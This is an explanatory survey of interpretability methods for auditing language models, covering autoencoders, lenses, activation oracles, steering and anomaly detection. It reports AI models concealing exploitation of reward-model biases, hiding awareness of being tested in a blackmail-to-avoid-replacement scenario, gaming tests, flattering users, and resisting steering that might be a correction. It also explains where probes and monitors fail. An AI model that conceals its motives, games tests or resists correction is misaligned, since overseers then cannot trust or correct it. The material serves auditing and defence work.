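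All the scores rose during the first 100 rounds of training. Reconstruction kept improving after that, but the ability to reveal a book's period or a method for solving a mathematics problem later declined. Developers who stop training when reconstruction is best may therefore miss the version that is best for auditing.

A harder test is whether the descriptions help predict behaviour. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected unexpected behaviours from ordinary prompts and measured the effects of editing those prompts. In one case, Gemma 3 27B gave the wrong range for a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. Renaming the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" reduced this to 1 in 30. An AI auditor then had to predict whether such edits would change the behaviour.

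Access to natural language autoencoders didn't improve predictions over reading the conversation alone, and neither did access to sparse autoencoders or models trained to answer questions about activations. The descriptions usually mentioned both the feature that the edit changed and the behaviour, but they explicitly said that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that had a real effect. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) likewise found that reconstructing activations better doesn't necessarily mean reconstructing behaviour better.

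Results were more encouraging in a benchmark built around a hidden motive. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had learned from invented documents about 52 supposed biases in the models that score AI outputs during training. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of these biases, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal that it was doing so. An AI auditor succeeded if it discovered that the model knew it was exploiting documented biases.

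According to Anthropic, auditors with a natural language autoencoder but no access to the training data identified the motive 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for auditors with other tools. This is an improvement, but the auditors still missed the motive in most attempts. The choice of layer also mattered, because autoencoders trained on a later layer often mentioned individual biases but not the concept that connected them. When the auditor could search only the part of the training data that contained the invented documents, the search worked well by itself and the autoencoder added nothing.

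### What the readings of Claude Opus 4.6 showed

Anthropic used the method before releasing Claude Opus 4.6. An early version sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or other languages. The descriptions referred to the eventual language long before the model wrote anything in it, as if the model represented the user as a native speaker of that language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected faulty training data, and found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language.

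In another case, the researchers rigged a calculator to return 492 when the correct answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had already worked out 491 and relied on its own answer. A separate method, which traces influences between features, supported this. Here the descriptions were most useful for generating hypotheses, which the researchers then tested in other ways.

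They also tested whether editing a reading would change the model's behaviour. A user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and the model almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the description of the model's activations, reconstructed an activation from each version, and added the difference to the model's activations. The model then gave odd numbers more often, which suggests that the edited state influences its choice. However, the original behaviour was fragile and didn't seem to recur through Anthropic's public interface. Šekrst and Geld point out that the state could be a belief about the reward, a record of the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs, since all three would respond to the same edit.

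The most important readings concerned a model's unstated awareness that it was being tested. In one test, Opus 4.6 could have blackmailed an engineer to avoid being replaced, but did not. Its written reasoning didn't mention a test, but a description of its activations included "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

The researchers generated descriptions at 50 random tokens in each response and counted the whole transcript as showing awareness of being tested if a grader flagged any of them. By this measure, the model showed awareness in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, it never mentioned a test in its output. In a test of destructive actions during coding, it showed awareness in 16% of transcripts.

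The measure depends heavily on the number of tokens. If each description had a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, independently of the others, 50 descriptions would flag $1 - 0.999^{50}$, or about 4.9%, of transcripts with no awareness. In a sample of real coding sessions, the method flagged 2 of 50, both conversations about designing evaluations. The method can also miss awareness. On the blackmail test, the model openly mentioned a test in more transcripts than the method flagged, apparently because the randomly chosen tokens were rarely near the relevant sentence.

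Since nobody can observe the model's belief directly, the researchers checked whether the measure moved as expected:

- It was higher on evaluations than in real use.
- On six evaluations, it rose when they steered the activations towards those for a prompt announcing a test, and fell when they steered the other way.
- When they rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic, it fell or stayed the same in every case, though several of the differences could be noise.

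This is good evidence that the descriptions track a real internal difference. Šekrst and Geld object that the difference might reflect how artificial a prompt looks, which would change in the same way under all three manipulations. Testing a prompt that looks artificial but clearly comes from a real user would help separate the two explanations.

### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens doesn't generate a description. It gives a list of words that an activation tends to make the model produce, now or later. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, start from the fact that a small change in an activation at layer $\ell$ shifts the model's final vectors by a roughly proportional amount. A matrix of slopes, the Jacobian, describes this shift. They average it over 1,000 prompts, over every position $t$ where the change could occur,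 and over every position $t'$ from there onwards:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\,t' \ge t,\,\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

To read an activation, they multiply it by this matrix and apply the model's normal conversion from final vectors to word scores, $W_U$:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\left(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\right)$$

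The logit lens is the special case in which $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix. Averaging over prompts matters because an activation can have an unusual effect in a single prompt. In a question about how many legs a spider has, the representation of a spider makes "8" more likely, but across many prompts it should more consistently make the word "spider" more likely.

The researchers tested the lens with prompts such as "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appeared in the lens, though not in the prompt or the answer. When they swapped the components for "spider" and "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions of this type, such swaps produced the expected answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in Haiku 4.5.

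They also used the lens to examine ordinary probe directions for these unspoken steps. The part of each direction that the lens could express accounted for about 10% to 15% of its variance, but swapping that part changed the answer on 61% of 90 questions. Swapping the rest changed the answer on 28%, which fell to 6% when the researchers prevented that swap from affecting the lens part. Most of what a probe picks up can therefore have little influence on the answer.

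Whether a model uses a representation also depends on the task. While Sonnet 4.5 read a Spanish passage, the word "Spanish" appeared in the lens. After the researchers replaced it with "French", the model named French as the language and chose Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in that language. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, so it must have relied on some other representation of the language.

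The lens can miss information. When the model continued a passage with fixed line lengths, it broke its lines in about the right places, but no character counts appeared in the lens. They appeared only when the researchers asked for the length or something that depended on it. The standard lens also covers only concepts that a single token can express, and its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the model.

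Two improvements followed in 2026. The R-lens, from Blank and colleagues, changes how the backward pass assigns credit, much as relevance patching does, to reduce errors that build up across layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe the J++ lens in *Circuits Updates*. It groups similar activations, calculates a separate Jacobian for each group, and combines these Jacobians using learned weights that mostly discard the noisiest groups. In their tests, it revealed intermediate steps more reliably than either earlier lens. The gains may depend on the task, since *U-Space* (2026) found that the R-lens didn't improve readings of uncertainty in the early layers.

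The most interesting result for safety testing comes from evaluations in which words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens. When Gurnee and colleagues removed these representations, the model sometimes showed harmful tendencies that it had not otherwise shown. This is stronger evidence than the lens readings alone because it links them to the model's behavior.

### Asking an activation a question

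An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions, such as "Is this statement true?", about another model's activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained oracles on about a million examples. In each example, the oracle had to answer a question about instructions the other model had received, answer a yes-or-no question about a text, or predict the words before or after the activations.

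The oracles were then tested on models with secrets. One set of models had learned to give hints about a word without revealing it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. On three of four auditing tasks, the best oracles matched or beat every other method, including those that used only the model's outputs.

Oracles are more convenient than autoencoders when an auditor already knows what to ask, but the question can suggest an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question changed their own oracles' scores by up to 10 percentage points, and that the oracles' output included made-up explanations stated with confidence. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues also report that oracle answers are often wrong and don't indicate when they are uncertain.

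*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle might also answer correctly by reconstructing the original text from the activations and answering from that. If an email contains an obvious scam, the oracle could recognise it even if the payment agent had not. Testing the oracle on facts that are absent from the text avoids this problem. When models had learned invented facts about people and the prompt gave only a name, oracles for open models recovered about 14% of the facts, compared with about 5% for an untrained copy.

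### How a reading goes wrong

| Failure | How it shows |
|---|---|
| The probe reads a correlated property | Accuracy falls on cases where the two properties differ |
| The information is present but unused | Readings are accurate, but editing the representation doesn't change the behaviour |
| The text reader invents | Details contradict the input, vary between neighbouring tokens, or stay the same when the activation comes from an unrelated text |
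| Labels run out | Accuracy is high wherever people can judge, and nobody can measure it elsewhere |

The last failure is the hardest to handle because it happens without warning. Denamganaï distinguishes truths about the input, about what an activation encodes, and about the whole computation, such as what a model plans. By reading the transcript, people can check only the first kind. For the other two, they face the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, as with the diamond in the vault.

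Researchers can create some labels by training a known property into a model. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) does this for a model's unspoken awareness that it is being tested, and checks whether the Jacobian lens's scores for related words can distinguish the behaviour. But methods that succeed on such models may not work on ordinary behaviour. The tools that failed to predict how prompt edits would change ordinary behaviour had all helped auditors find behaviours that researchers had trained into models.

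### Which belief claims researchers can certify

Researchers can certify a probe's accuracy where people can supply the labels. If a probe makes no mistakes on 3,000 new, independently sampled invoices, its error rate on invoices of that kind is below about 0.1% with 95% confidence. This certifies that the probe predicts which invoices people would call fraudulent. To claim that the agent believes an invoice is fraudulent, researchers must also show that the agent uses the representation the probe detects.

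They can certify that too, for a stated set of tasks. Success in 70% of 50 swaps gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 56% to 81%, if the questions are a random sample of the kind the claim covers. This supports the claim that a representation often carries an intermediate step in these questions. It doesn't show that the representation did so for any particular answer, and it doesn't cover tasks like continuing the Spanish passage, where the model uses something else.

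Several manipulations provide good evidence that Opus 4.6 has an internal state that differs between tests and real use, even when the model doesn't mention a test. It is plausible but less certain that this state is a belief about being tested. Nobody can yet put a margin of error on how often the model holds that belief, so developers can use the readings to compare evaluations but not to correct the failure rates those evaluations measure.

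A single sentence from a natural language autoencoder or an activation oracle can't establish that a model holds a belief unless another method confirms it. Current methods also can't establish that a belief is absent. A probe may use the wrong concepts, an autoencoder may read the wrong layer or token, and a lens's vocabulary may lack a word for what the model represents. Developers who find no sign of test awareness therefore can't conclude that the model was unaware of being tested.

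## Steering many weak influences together

A developer who finds that an agent pays the wrong invoices will want to change its behaviour as well as understand it. If the agent had a separable goal and planner, the developer could rewrite the goal. But when a hundred weak cues add up to one approval, there is no single switch, and weakening any one cue barely changes the outcome. The alternative is to push on many directions at once, by adding a weighted sum of steering vectors to an activation $h$:

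$$h' = h + \sum_i \alpha_i v_i$$

Adding a vector $v_i$ makes some behaviour more likely, and the sign and size of its weight $\alpha_i$ set whether to encourage or discourage that behaviour and how strongly. Researchers used a two-term sum of this kind when they subtracted the maze network's cheese vector and added its top-right vector. The developer chooses the weights to get a combination of effects, such as fewer suspicious payments and no change in routine ones.

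Even in a very simple agent, a push can have unwanted effects. With logging off, the invented payment agent gives an urgent request from a stranger a score of 1 and approves it. Subtracting 1.5 from every score would stop this, but the agent would also stop paying routine invoices from known suppliers, which score 1 when logging is on. Separating two requests with the same score requires a push that depends on the context, such as subtracting 1.5 only from urgent requests. This has the same effect as cutting the urgency weight to 0.5, and it leaves the routine invoice's score unchanged.

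### Choosing the directions and the weights

Activations in a language model have thousands of dimensions, which gives a developer more room to separate cases. Finding a good combination takes four steps:

1. Build each direction from contrasting examples. Run the model on examples that show a trait and examples that don't, average the activations in each group, and subtract one average from the other.
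2. Add each direction by itself and measure its effect on every behaviour of interest. Let $E_{ij}$ be the change in behaviour $i$ from one unit of direction $j$.
3. Write down the wanted changes, $b$, and solve for the weights.
4. Apply the whole combination to new examples and measure everything again, including abilities that nobody meant to change.

If there are as many directions as behaviours, the third step may have an exact solution, $E\alpha = b$. With more behaviours than directions it usually doesn't, so the developer looks for the weights that come closest without pushing too hard:

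$$\min_\alpha \; \lVert E\alpha - b \rVert^2 + \lambda \Big\lVert \sum_i \alpha_i v_i \Big\rVert^2$$

A larger $\lambda$ gives a gentler push that misses the wanted profile by more.

Choosing the contrasting examples takes care, because a direction also reflects anything else that differs between the groups. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words. They averaged the activations for each emotion and subtracted the average over all emotions. They then removed the main directions in which activations vary on emotionally neutral text, because these had sometimes distorted the readings.

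According to *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026), adding a direction that controls a behaviour should produce that behaviour, and removing the direction from the activations should suppress it. The cheese vector did not meet this standard, because adding it had no effect.

Asking the model how it would behave is a poor substitute for measuring its behaviour in the second step. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) steered four open models with vectors built in nine different ways, while the models either answered a questionnaire about risk or performed a risk-taking task. The directions that changed the models' answers were largely separate from those that changed their behaviour in the task, so a developer who checked only the questionnaire could believe that a model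 had become cautious when its behaviour had hardly changed.

### What overlap costs

Directions for related traits tend to point in similar directions. Suppose $v_1$ and $v_2$ both have length 1 and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.6. For simplicity, assume that the strength of each trait is just the activation's projection onto its vector. Adding $v_1$ then raises the first trait by 1, but it also raises the second by 0.6. To leave the second trait unchanged, the weights must satisfy

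$$\alpha_1 + 0.6\,\alpha_2 = 1, \qquad 0.6\,\alpha_1 + \alpha_2 = 0$$

The solution is $\alpha_1 = 1.56$ and $\alpha_2 = -0.94$. The length of the combined push is

$$\sqrt{\alpha_1^2 + \alpha_2^2 + 2(0.6)\,\alpha_1\alpha_2} = 1.25$$

whereas a push of length 1 would do if the second trait didn't matter. For a cosine of $c$, the length is $1/\sqrt{1-c^2}$. Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, found a cosine of 0.87 between the vectors for seeking power and for coordinating with other AIs in Llama 2 7B Chat, an older open model. Separating those two by this method takes weights of about 4.1 and −3.6 and a push about twice as long.

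Many small overlaps can be as harmful as one large one. Suppose a developer wants to raise one trait while holding several others fixed. The vectors for the other traits are perpendicular to each other, but each has a cosine of 0.3 with the target vector.

| Traits held fixed | Weight on the target | Weight on each other vector | Length of the push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | – | 1 |
| 5 | 1.8 | −0.5 | 1.3 |
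| 10 | 10 | −3 | 3.2 |
| 11 | 100 | −30 | 10 |

With 11 traits held fixed, only 1% of the target's squared length is independent of the other vectors, so the developer has to magnify that remainder greatly, which also magnifies any error in the estimated directions. A developer can avoid this by using the penalty $\lambda$, which lets some of the other traits move a little.

### Warm without being sycophantic

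Correcting for overlap helps in practice, though less than the geometry implies. Ogasawara and colleagues use the example of an AI therapist, which should be warm towards patients without simply agreeing with them. They tried to make a model both less sycophantic and warmer, and counted how often it favoured the sycophantic or the warm answer to multiple-choice questions.

| Steering | Sycophantic answers | Warm answers |
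|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0% | 61.5% |
| Less sycophancy | 46.0% | 26.5% |
| More warmth | 84.5% | 66.0% |
| Both, simply added | 51.5% | 30.0% |
| Both, corrected for overlap | 51.5% | 42.0% |

Reducing sycophancy also removed more than half of the warmth, and adding the warmth vector restored very little of it. The correction recovered another 12 percentage points without increasing sycophancy, but the model was still much less warm than before. Ogasawara and colleagues suspect that part of the link between the traits is real. Hardly any of their examples were warm without being sycophantic, so the directions themselves may mix the two.

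Simply adding steering vectors together also becomes less effective as more traits are added. Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues (2026), in *ORBIT*, steered Llama 3.2 3B towards conversational tones such as "concise" and "expert", and an AI judge rated each tone from 0 to 10. Steering towards one tone raised its rating by 1.95 points on average, compared with 0.66 for two tones at once and 0.27 for three. Part of the decline may be due to the combinations having higher ratings before steering. But the vectors for "concise" and "expert" also had a cosine of −0.45, so each partly cancelled the other. In another set of traits, the longest vector at one layer was 2.8 times as long as the shortest, so one trait can dominate the sum.

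Ghasemi and colleagues propose rotating the activation instead of adding to it. They rotate only the part that lies in the space spanned by the trait vectors, turning it towards a combined target. They do this only at tokens where the activation points away from a wanted trait, and can add a small push afterwards. In Llama 3.2 3B, this raised the ratings for three tones by 0.57 points. In the two other models they tested, plain addition gave slightly higher average ratings across three tones than rotation did, but it improved some tones at the expense of others.

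*Beyond Linear Steering* (2025) trains a classifier to recognise all the traits together and pushes each activation in the direction of the classifier's gradient, instead of adding vectors. When Ghasemi and colleagues tested this method, it often barely changed the ratings.

Adding steering vectors works well when they are nearly perpendicular. In *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) steered four open models to answer English questions briefly and in another language. The language and brevity vectors were roughly perpendicular in most layers, and adding them produced both effects when each was applied at a suitable layer and strength. Language steering worked best in early layers and brevity steering in middle ones. At the latest layer tested, language steering didn't work at any strength.

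Steering can damage qualities that the scores for the intended traits don't measure. Kang and colleagues list one answer about vaccination as a success because it was short and in German, but the German is ungrammatical.

### When a bigger push does less

All of these calculations assume that doubling a push doubles its effect. Ogasawara and colleagues measured how strongly Llama 2 7B Chat favoured power-seeking answers as they varied the weight on the vector for power, where a weight of 1 adds the full difference between the two group averages. The effect peaked at a weight of about 0.5 and then declined. With negative weights, it levelled off at about −0.6. A developer who chose a weight of 1 by extrapolating from the slope near zero would therefore have got less of the trait than with a weight of 0.5.

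Normalisation is one reason. Before each block, the model rescales its running vector to a standard length, so a large push shrinks everything else. If an activation has length 10, a perpendicular push of length 5 reduces the original content to 89% of its usual size after rescaling, and a push of length 30 reduces it to 32%. With the larger push, later layers have much less information about what the user asked.

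Choosing a suitable strength can matter more than correcting for overlap. When Ogasawara and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B to be more truthful, less toxic and less biased, simply adding the vectors at full strength made it worse on all three tests. Truthfulness, for example, fell from 63% to 43.5%. They got better results by setting the level of a trait instead of pushing by a fixed amount:

$$x' = x + (t - u \cdot x)\,u$$

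where $u$ is the trait's direction, with length 1, and $t$ is the wanted level. An activation already at that level doesn't move, and one far from it moves a long way. With this method, truthfulness rose to 84%. Adding the correction for overlap gave 78.5%, so in this case the correction made the result slightly worse.

The correction lets a developer set two overlapping traits in either order and get the same result. Without it, setting the second trait disturbs the first.

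Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, shows how badly the linear picture can fail. He trained a single vector that steers a language model towards any of four tasks, such as writing in a negative tone, depending only on the vector's length. He also trained two vectors that each work for their own task, but whose sum steers the model towards an unrelated third one.

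Hewitt optimised these vectors to behave strangely, so they don't show how often vectors built from averages would do the same. He replies that an average of activations isn't obviously more natural than an optimised vector, and that optimised vectors usually steer better. His examples are still a good reason never to skip the fourth step, because testing each vector separately, at one strength, can't guarantee how their sum will behave.

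### Emotions and personas

The best evidence that a direction can influence a capable model's choices comes from research on emotion concepts. Sofroniew and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 pairs of activities from a set of 64 and asked it to choose one from each pair. The activities ranged from "be trusted with something important to someone" to helping to defraud elderly people. They used the choices to calculate an Elo score, a chess-style rating, for each activity. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to have high scores (correlation 0.71), and those that activated the "hostile" vector tended to have low ones (correlation −0.74).

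To test whether the vectors influenced the choices, Sofroniew and colleagues steered the activations at the words describing half of the activities and left the other half unchanged as a control. Each added vector was half as long as a typical activation. The "blissful" vector raised the score of the steered activities by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that previously won half of its comparisons would win about 77% with the "blissful" vector and about 15% with the "hostile" vector. Across 35 emotions, the correlations from the unsteered model predicted the effects of steering well ($r = 0.85$).

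This is unusually strong evidence because the researchers predicted many effects. However, it covers only stated choices between short descriptions, under strong steering. The same emotion vectors also affect how often the model flatters users, exploits flaws in its tests or resorts to blackmail. In the matrix $E$, the column for such a vector has hardly any zeros. These effects make the vectors promising for safety, but a developer who uses one to change a model's tone may also change its honesty.

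Persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, apply a similar method to character traits. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the method needs only a written description of a trait, from which it automatically produces the contrasting examples. Adding the vector with a negative weight can suppress a trait that later training introduced by accident. Developers can also monitor the projection onto the vector without steering. Other researchers have built ten such vectors, one for each end of psychology's "Big Five" personality dimensions, and found that adding and subtracting them can produce combinations of traits.

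### Neurons, learned features and plain instructions

A developer can steer with vectors the model already contains instead of building directions from contrasting examples. Each neuron in a feed-forward block adds a fixed vector to the activations, in proportion to how active the neuron is. Shone and Dunlap therefore describe a neuron as a steering vector that the context switches on and off. The neurons they selected steered open models about as well as vectors that required training. They also moved neurons' outputs from one layer to another and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, so a developer has some freedom about where to apply it.

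Results for sparse autoencoders have been mixed. On *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark for steering, their features did worse than several simple baselines. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that the problem was partly how researchers had chosen and labelled the features. By using labelled examples for both steps, Jørgensen and Hansen brought the features' performance close to that of LoRA, a form of finetuning that trains a small set of additional weights. How a developer selects a direction may therefore matter more than whether it comes from a neuron, a learned feature or an average.

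Developers can also change a model's behavior by telling it what to do. In the replays of the UK cybersecurity incident, a written prohibition stopped most of the attacks. When a sentence in the prompt gets the same result as steering, developers have little reason to edit activations. Steering is more attractive for the remaining cases, in which the model doesn't follow the instruction.

### Models that recover from steering

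A model may also counteract steering. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered models towards subjects unrelated to the user's question. In 3.8% of cases, Llama 3.3 70B broke off with words such as "wait, that's not right" and returned to the question while the steering was still active. Smaller models did this less often.

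The researchers found 26 learned features that contribute to the recovery. Switching them off reduced the rate of repeated attempts by 25%, so most of the recovery must depend on something else. That rate counts only recoveries that the model announced, so it would miss any case where the model drifted back to its usual behaviour without comment.

This resistance could protect a model against someone who tampers with its activations. But McKenzie and colleagues point out that a model has no way to distinguish hostile steering from helpful steering, so it could also resist a correction. A safety measure that works at the start of an answer may have worn off by the end, so auditors should measure its effect over the whole task.

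### Changing the drives in training

Shard theory suggests intervening earlier, during training. If reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, developers can influence which drives form by choosing what a model encounters and what earns reward. For example, if reviewers had been able to trace the payment agent's bad approvals without a log, training would not have pushed the agent to give logging separate weight.

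Steering at run time leaves that weight in place and compensates for it. A developer can adjust the steering in minutes, compare the same model with and without it, and switch it off if something goes wrong. Training can remove the cause of a problem and needs no extra machinery afterwards, but it changes many things at once and is hard to reverse. Training also requires developers to know in advance which drives a set of experiences will produce. Shard theory offers a way to think about this, but no method yet for calculating the answer.

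Nor does changing the weights necessarily reshape a drive. In 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra improved the mathematics of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small open model, by writing a program that edited its weights. Astra had noticed that the model often got stuck repeating itself, and built a direction from short invented texts with and without repetition. ZhiW (2026), in *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"*, shows that the edit amounts to steering. If $W$ is a weight matrix and $a$ its input, an edit of this kind has the form

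$$(W + d\,s^\top)\,a = Wa + (s \cdot a)\,d$$

so it pushes along a fixed direction $d$ with a strength that depends on the context. This is the same kind of push that worked for the payment agent, and ZhiW and colleagues improved the result further by training $s$. It is useful because it intervenes more strongly in some contexts than in others, but the computation that produces the repetition may still be there underneath.

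"Unlearning" methods try to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, for example about cyberattacks. Shone and Dunlap examined the neurons of models trained this way and found that most of the methods they tested seem to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, through mechanisms that resemble a backdoor. The models did worse on questions about the subject, which is what the developers measured, but the facts were still in the weights.

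### What developers can claim after steering

Successful steering supports the claim that adding this direction, at this layer and strength, caused this much change in this behaviour on these inputs. With enough independent examples, developers can put a margin of error on the change, but they can't infer that the unwanted drive is gone. Suppose the payment agent's developers accept that some invoices will go unpaid and use the fixed push of −1.5. Every urgent request from a stranger in their tests now scores −0.5, and the agent rejects it. Then a fraudster finds a wording that activates the urgency cue at twice its usual strength. The score is $-1 + 2 \times 2 - 1.5 = 1.5$, and the agent pays. The urgency weight is still 2, and the push was large enough for the urgency in the developers' tests but not for this stronger activation.

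A claim about how often the steered agent fails needs separate tests of that agent. A test run with no failures gives an upper limit on the failure rate, but only for the weights $\alpha$ used in that run. Changing even one weight to fix a newly discovered problem creates an untested agent. The developers can repeat the old tests to look for new failures, but if they used those results to choose the change, they need fresh samples before they can state a new limit.

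## Flagging decisions made for unusual reasons

In the last example, a fraudster found a wording that no test had covered, and the steered agent paid. Developers can't try every wording in advance, but they can monitor the agent at work and hold any payment it approved in an unusual way. Paul Christiano proposed this approach, called mechanistic anomaly detection, in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022).

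In a 2023 interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP, Mark Xu of ARC described a simpler version of the idea used in factories, where someone measures every widget and rejects any that is several standard deviations from the average. This can work even if nobody knows what a bad widget looks like. Mechanistic anomaly detection applies the same idea to how a model reaches its outputs, because a bad output may look exactly like a good one.

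### The usual explanation

Christiano's proposal comes down to four steps:

1. Collect a trusted set, which consists of examples on which the model behaves well for acceptable reasons.
2. Find an explanation of this behaviour in terms of the model's weights and the kind of input it receives.
3. For each new output, check whether the same explanation accounts for it.
4. If it doesn't, stop the action or send it to someone for review.

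To flag a decision made for unusual reasons, a computer must be able to find the explanation and check whether it applies. People don't need to understand the explanation, or know what the model's goal is or whether it has one.

Suppose the trusted set for the invented payment agent contains only requests with logging on. The agent's full score is $-1 + 4K + 2U - 2L$, but on these requests the shorter formula $-1 + 4K$ always gives the same decision, so the agent approves them because the supplier is known. The table shows what happens when the company turns logging off.

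| Request with logging off | Usual explanation, $-1 + 4K$ | Actual score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known supplier, not urgent | 3, approve | 3, approve | No flag |
| Known supplier, urgent | 3, approve | 5, approve | No flag |
| Unknown supplier, not urgent | −1, reject | −1, reject | No flag |
| Unknown supplier, urgent | −1, reject | 1, approve | Flag |

All four requests are unlike anything in the trusted set, so a detector that looked only for unfamiliar inputs might flag all of them. But the usual explanation fails only for the suspicious approval. Christiano points out that a model can process a strange input in the normal way or an innocent-looking input in a strange way.

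There is a catch, because the agent's full formula also explains every trusted decision, and it explains the suspicious approval too. An auditor who used the full formula would never flag anything. Christiano's solution is to try every partial explanation that accounts for nearly all of the trusted behaviour, and to flag a new output if any of them fails to explain it. In the simplest case, the model has $N$ separate reasons for approving an invoice, and reason $k$ accounts for a share $p_k$ of the trusted approvals. A set of reasons $S$ is "plausibly good" if

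$$\sum_{k \in S} p_k \ge 1 - \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is an upper limit on how often the model acted for a bad reason in the trusted set. Suppose a more complicated agent has these reasons:

| Reason for approval | Share of trusted approvals |
|---|---|
| Known supplier | 95% |
| Matching purchase order | 4.4% |
| Standing contract | 0.5% |
| Forged delivery note | 0.1% |

If $\varepsilon$ is 1%, a plausibly good set can leave out both the standing contracts and the forged notes, so the method flags approvals of either kind. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.2%, the set can leave out only the forged notes, and the false alarms about contracts stop. So $\varepsilon$ has to be higher than the total share of bad reasons and lower than the share of any good one, which is impossible if some good reason is rarer than the bad ones combined. ARC gives an extreme case with a billion equally common harmless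 reasons and an $\varepsilon$ of one in a billion, where every harmless reason is as suspicious as tampering. Lowering $\varepsilon$ fixes this but requires an even cleaner trusted set.

Real mechanisms overlap and don't add up this neatly. In 2022, ARC had no adequate definition of an explanation, let alone a way of finding one for a large network. The detectors that researchers have built so far use statistical substitutes for explanations.

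### Distance from the usual activations

The simplest substitute assumes that an unusual process leaves unusual activations. Researchers record the activations for the trusted examples and calculate their average, $\mu$, and their covariance matrix, $\Sigma$, which describes how much each activation varies and how activations vary together. The Mahalanobis distance of a new set of activations $x$ is

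$$D(x) = \sqrt{(x - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x - \mu)}$$

If the activations vary independently, this amounts to dividing each activation's deviation by that activation's usual spread. A deviation of 2 counts as 0.5 for an activation whose usual spread is 4, but as 4 for one whose usual spread is 0.5. An input that deviates by 2 in both activations has a distance of $\sqrt{0.5^2 + 4^2}$, or about 4.03, and almost all of this comes from the activation that normally varies less.

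The distance can also reveal unusual combinations of activations that are not unusual by themselves. Suppose two activations each have a standard deviation of 1 and usually rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. If both are 1 above average, the distance is about 1.03. If one is 1 above average and the other is 1 below, the distance is about 4.47.

However, strange activations don't always mean a strange reason. An invoice in an unfamiliar language might score high even if the agent approves it for an ordinary reason, such as a familiar supplier. Anyone who controls a model's training may also be able to make an abnormal process produce normal-looking activations.

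### Models with two ways of answering

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested this detector and many others on models that had learned both a normal and an abnormal way of answering. They trained two open models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, on questions about arithmetic, city populations, the sentiment of a text and other subjects. The models learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained a name from one group, such as Alice, and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it contained a name from another group, such as Bob. The faulty rule still gives the right answer sometimes.

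The trusted set contained easy questions with four of the Alice-like names. The test questions were harder and used twelve other names from each group. In an earlier version with only one name per group, a detector could succeed just by checking whether "Alice" was missing. Adding names made detection harder, or no easier, in all but one of the datasets compared.

Researchers often score a detector by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen anomalous case a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The table shows the best detector's average AUROC across subjects.

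| Data available to the detector | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted set and unlabelled test cases | 0.936 | 0.791 |
| Trusted set only | 0.852 | 0.762 |

The detectors in the first row had access to unlabeled test cases, some of which were anomalies, so they resemble a monitor that developers improve as they collect cases from real use. A monitor that must catch the first anomaly it encounters is more like the detectors in the second row.

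No detector worked on every task. For Llama, the average score across detectors was between 0.89 and 0.97 on the five arithmetic subjects, but only 0.49 on populations and 0.53 on sentiment, even though Llama had learned the faulty rules for both. For Mistral, the average was 0.91 on populations and 0.49 on sentiment. A developer therefore can't assume that a detector that did well on other tasks will beat chance on a new one. Detection was worse on Llama, the more capable model, but two models are too few to show a trend, and Llama had often learned the faulty rules less thoroughly.

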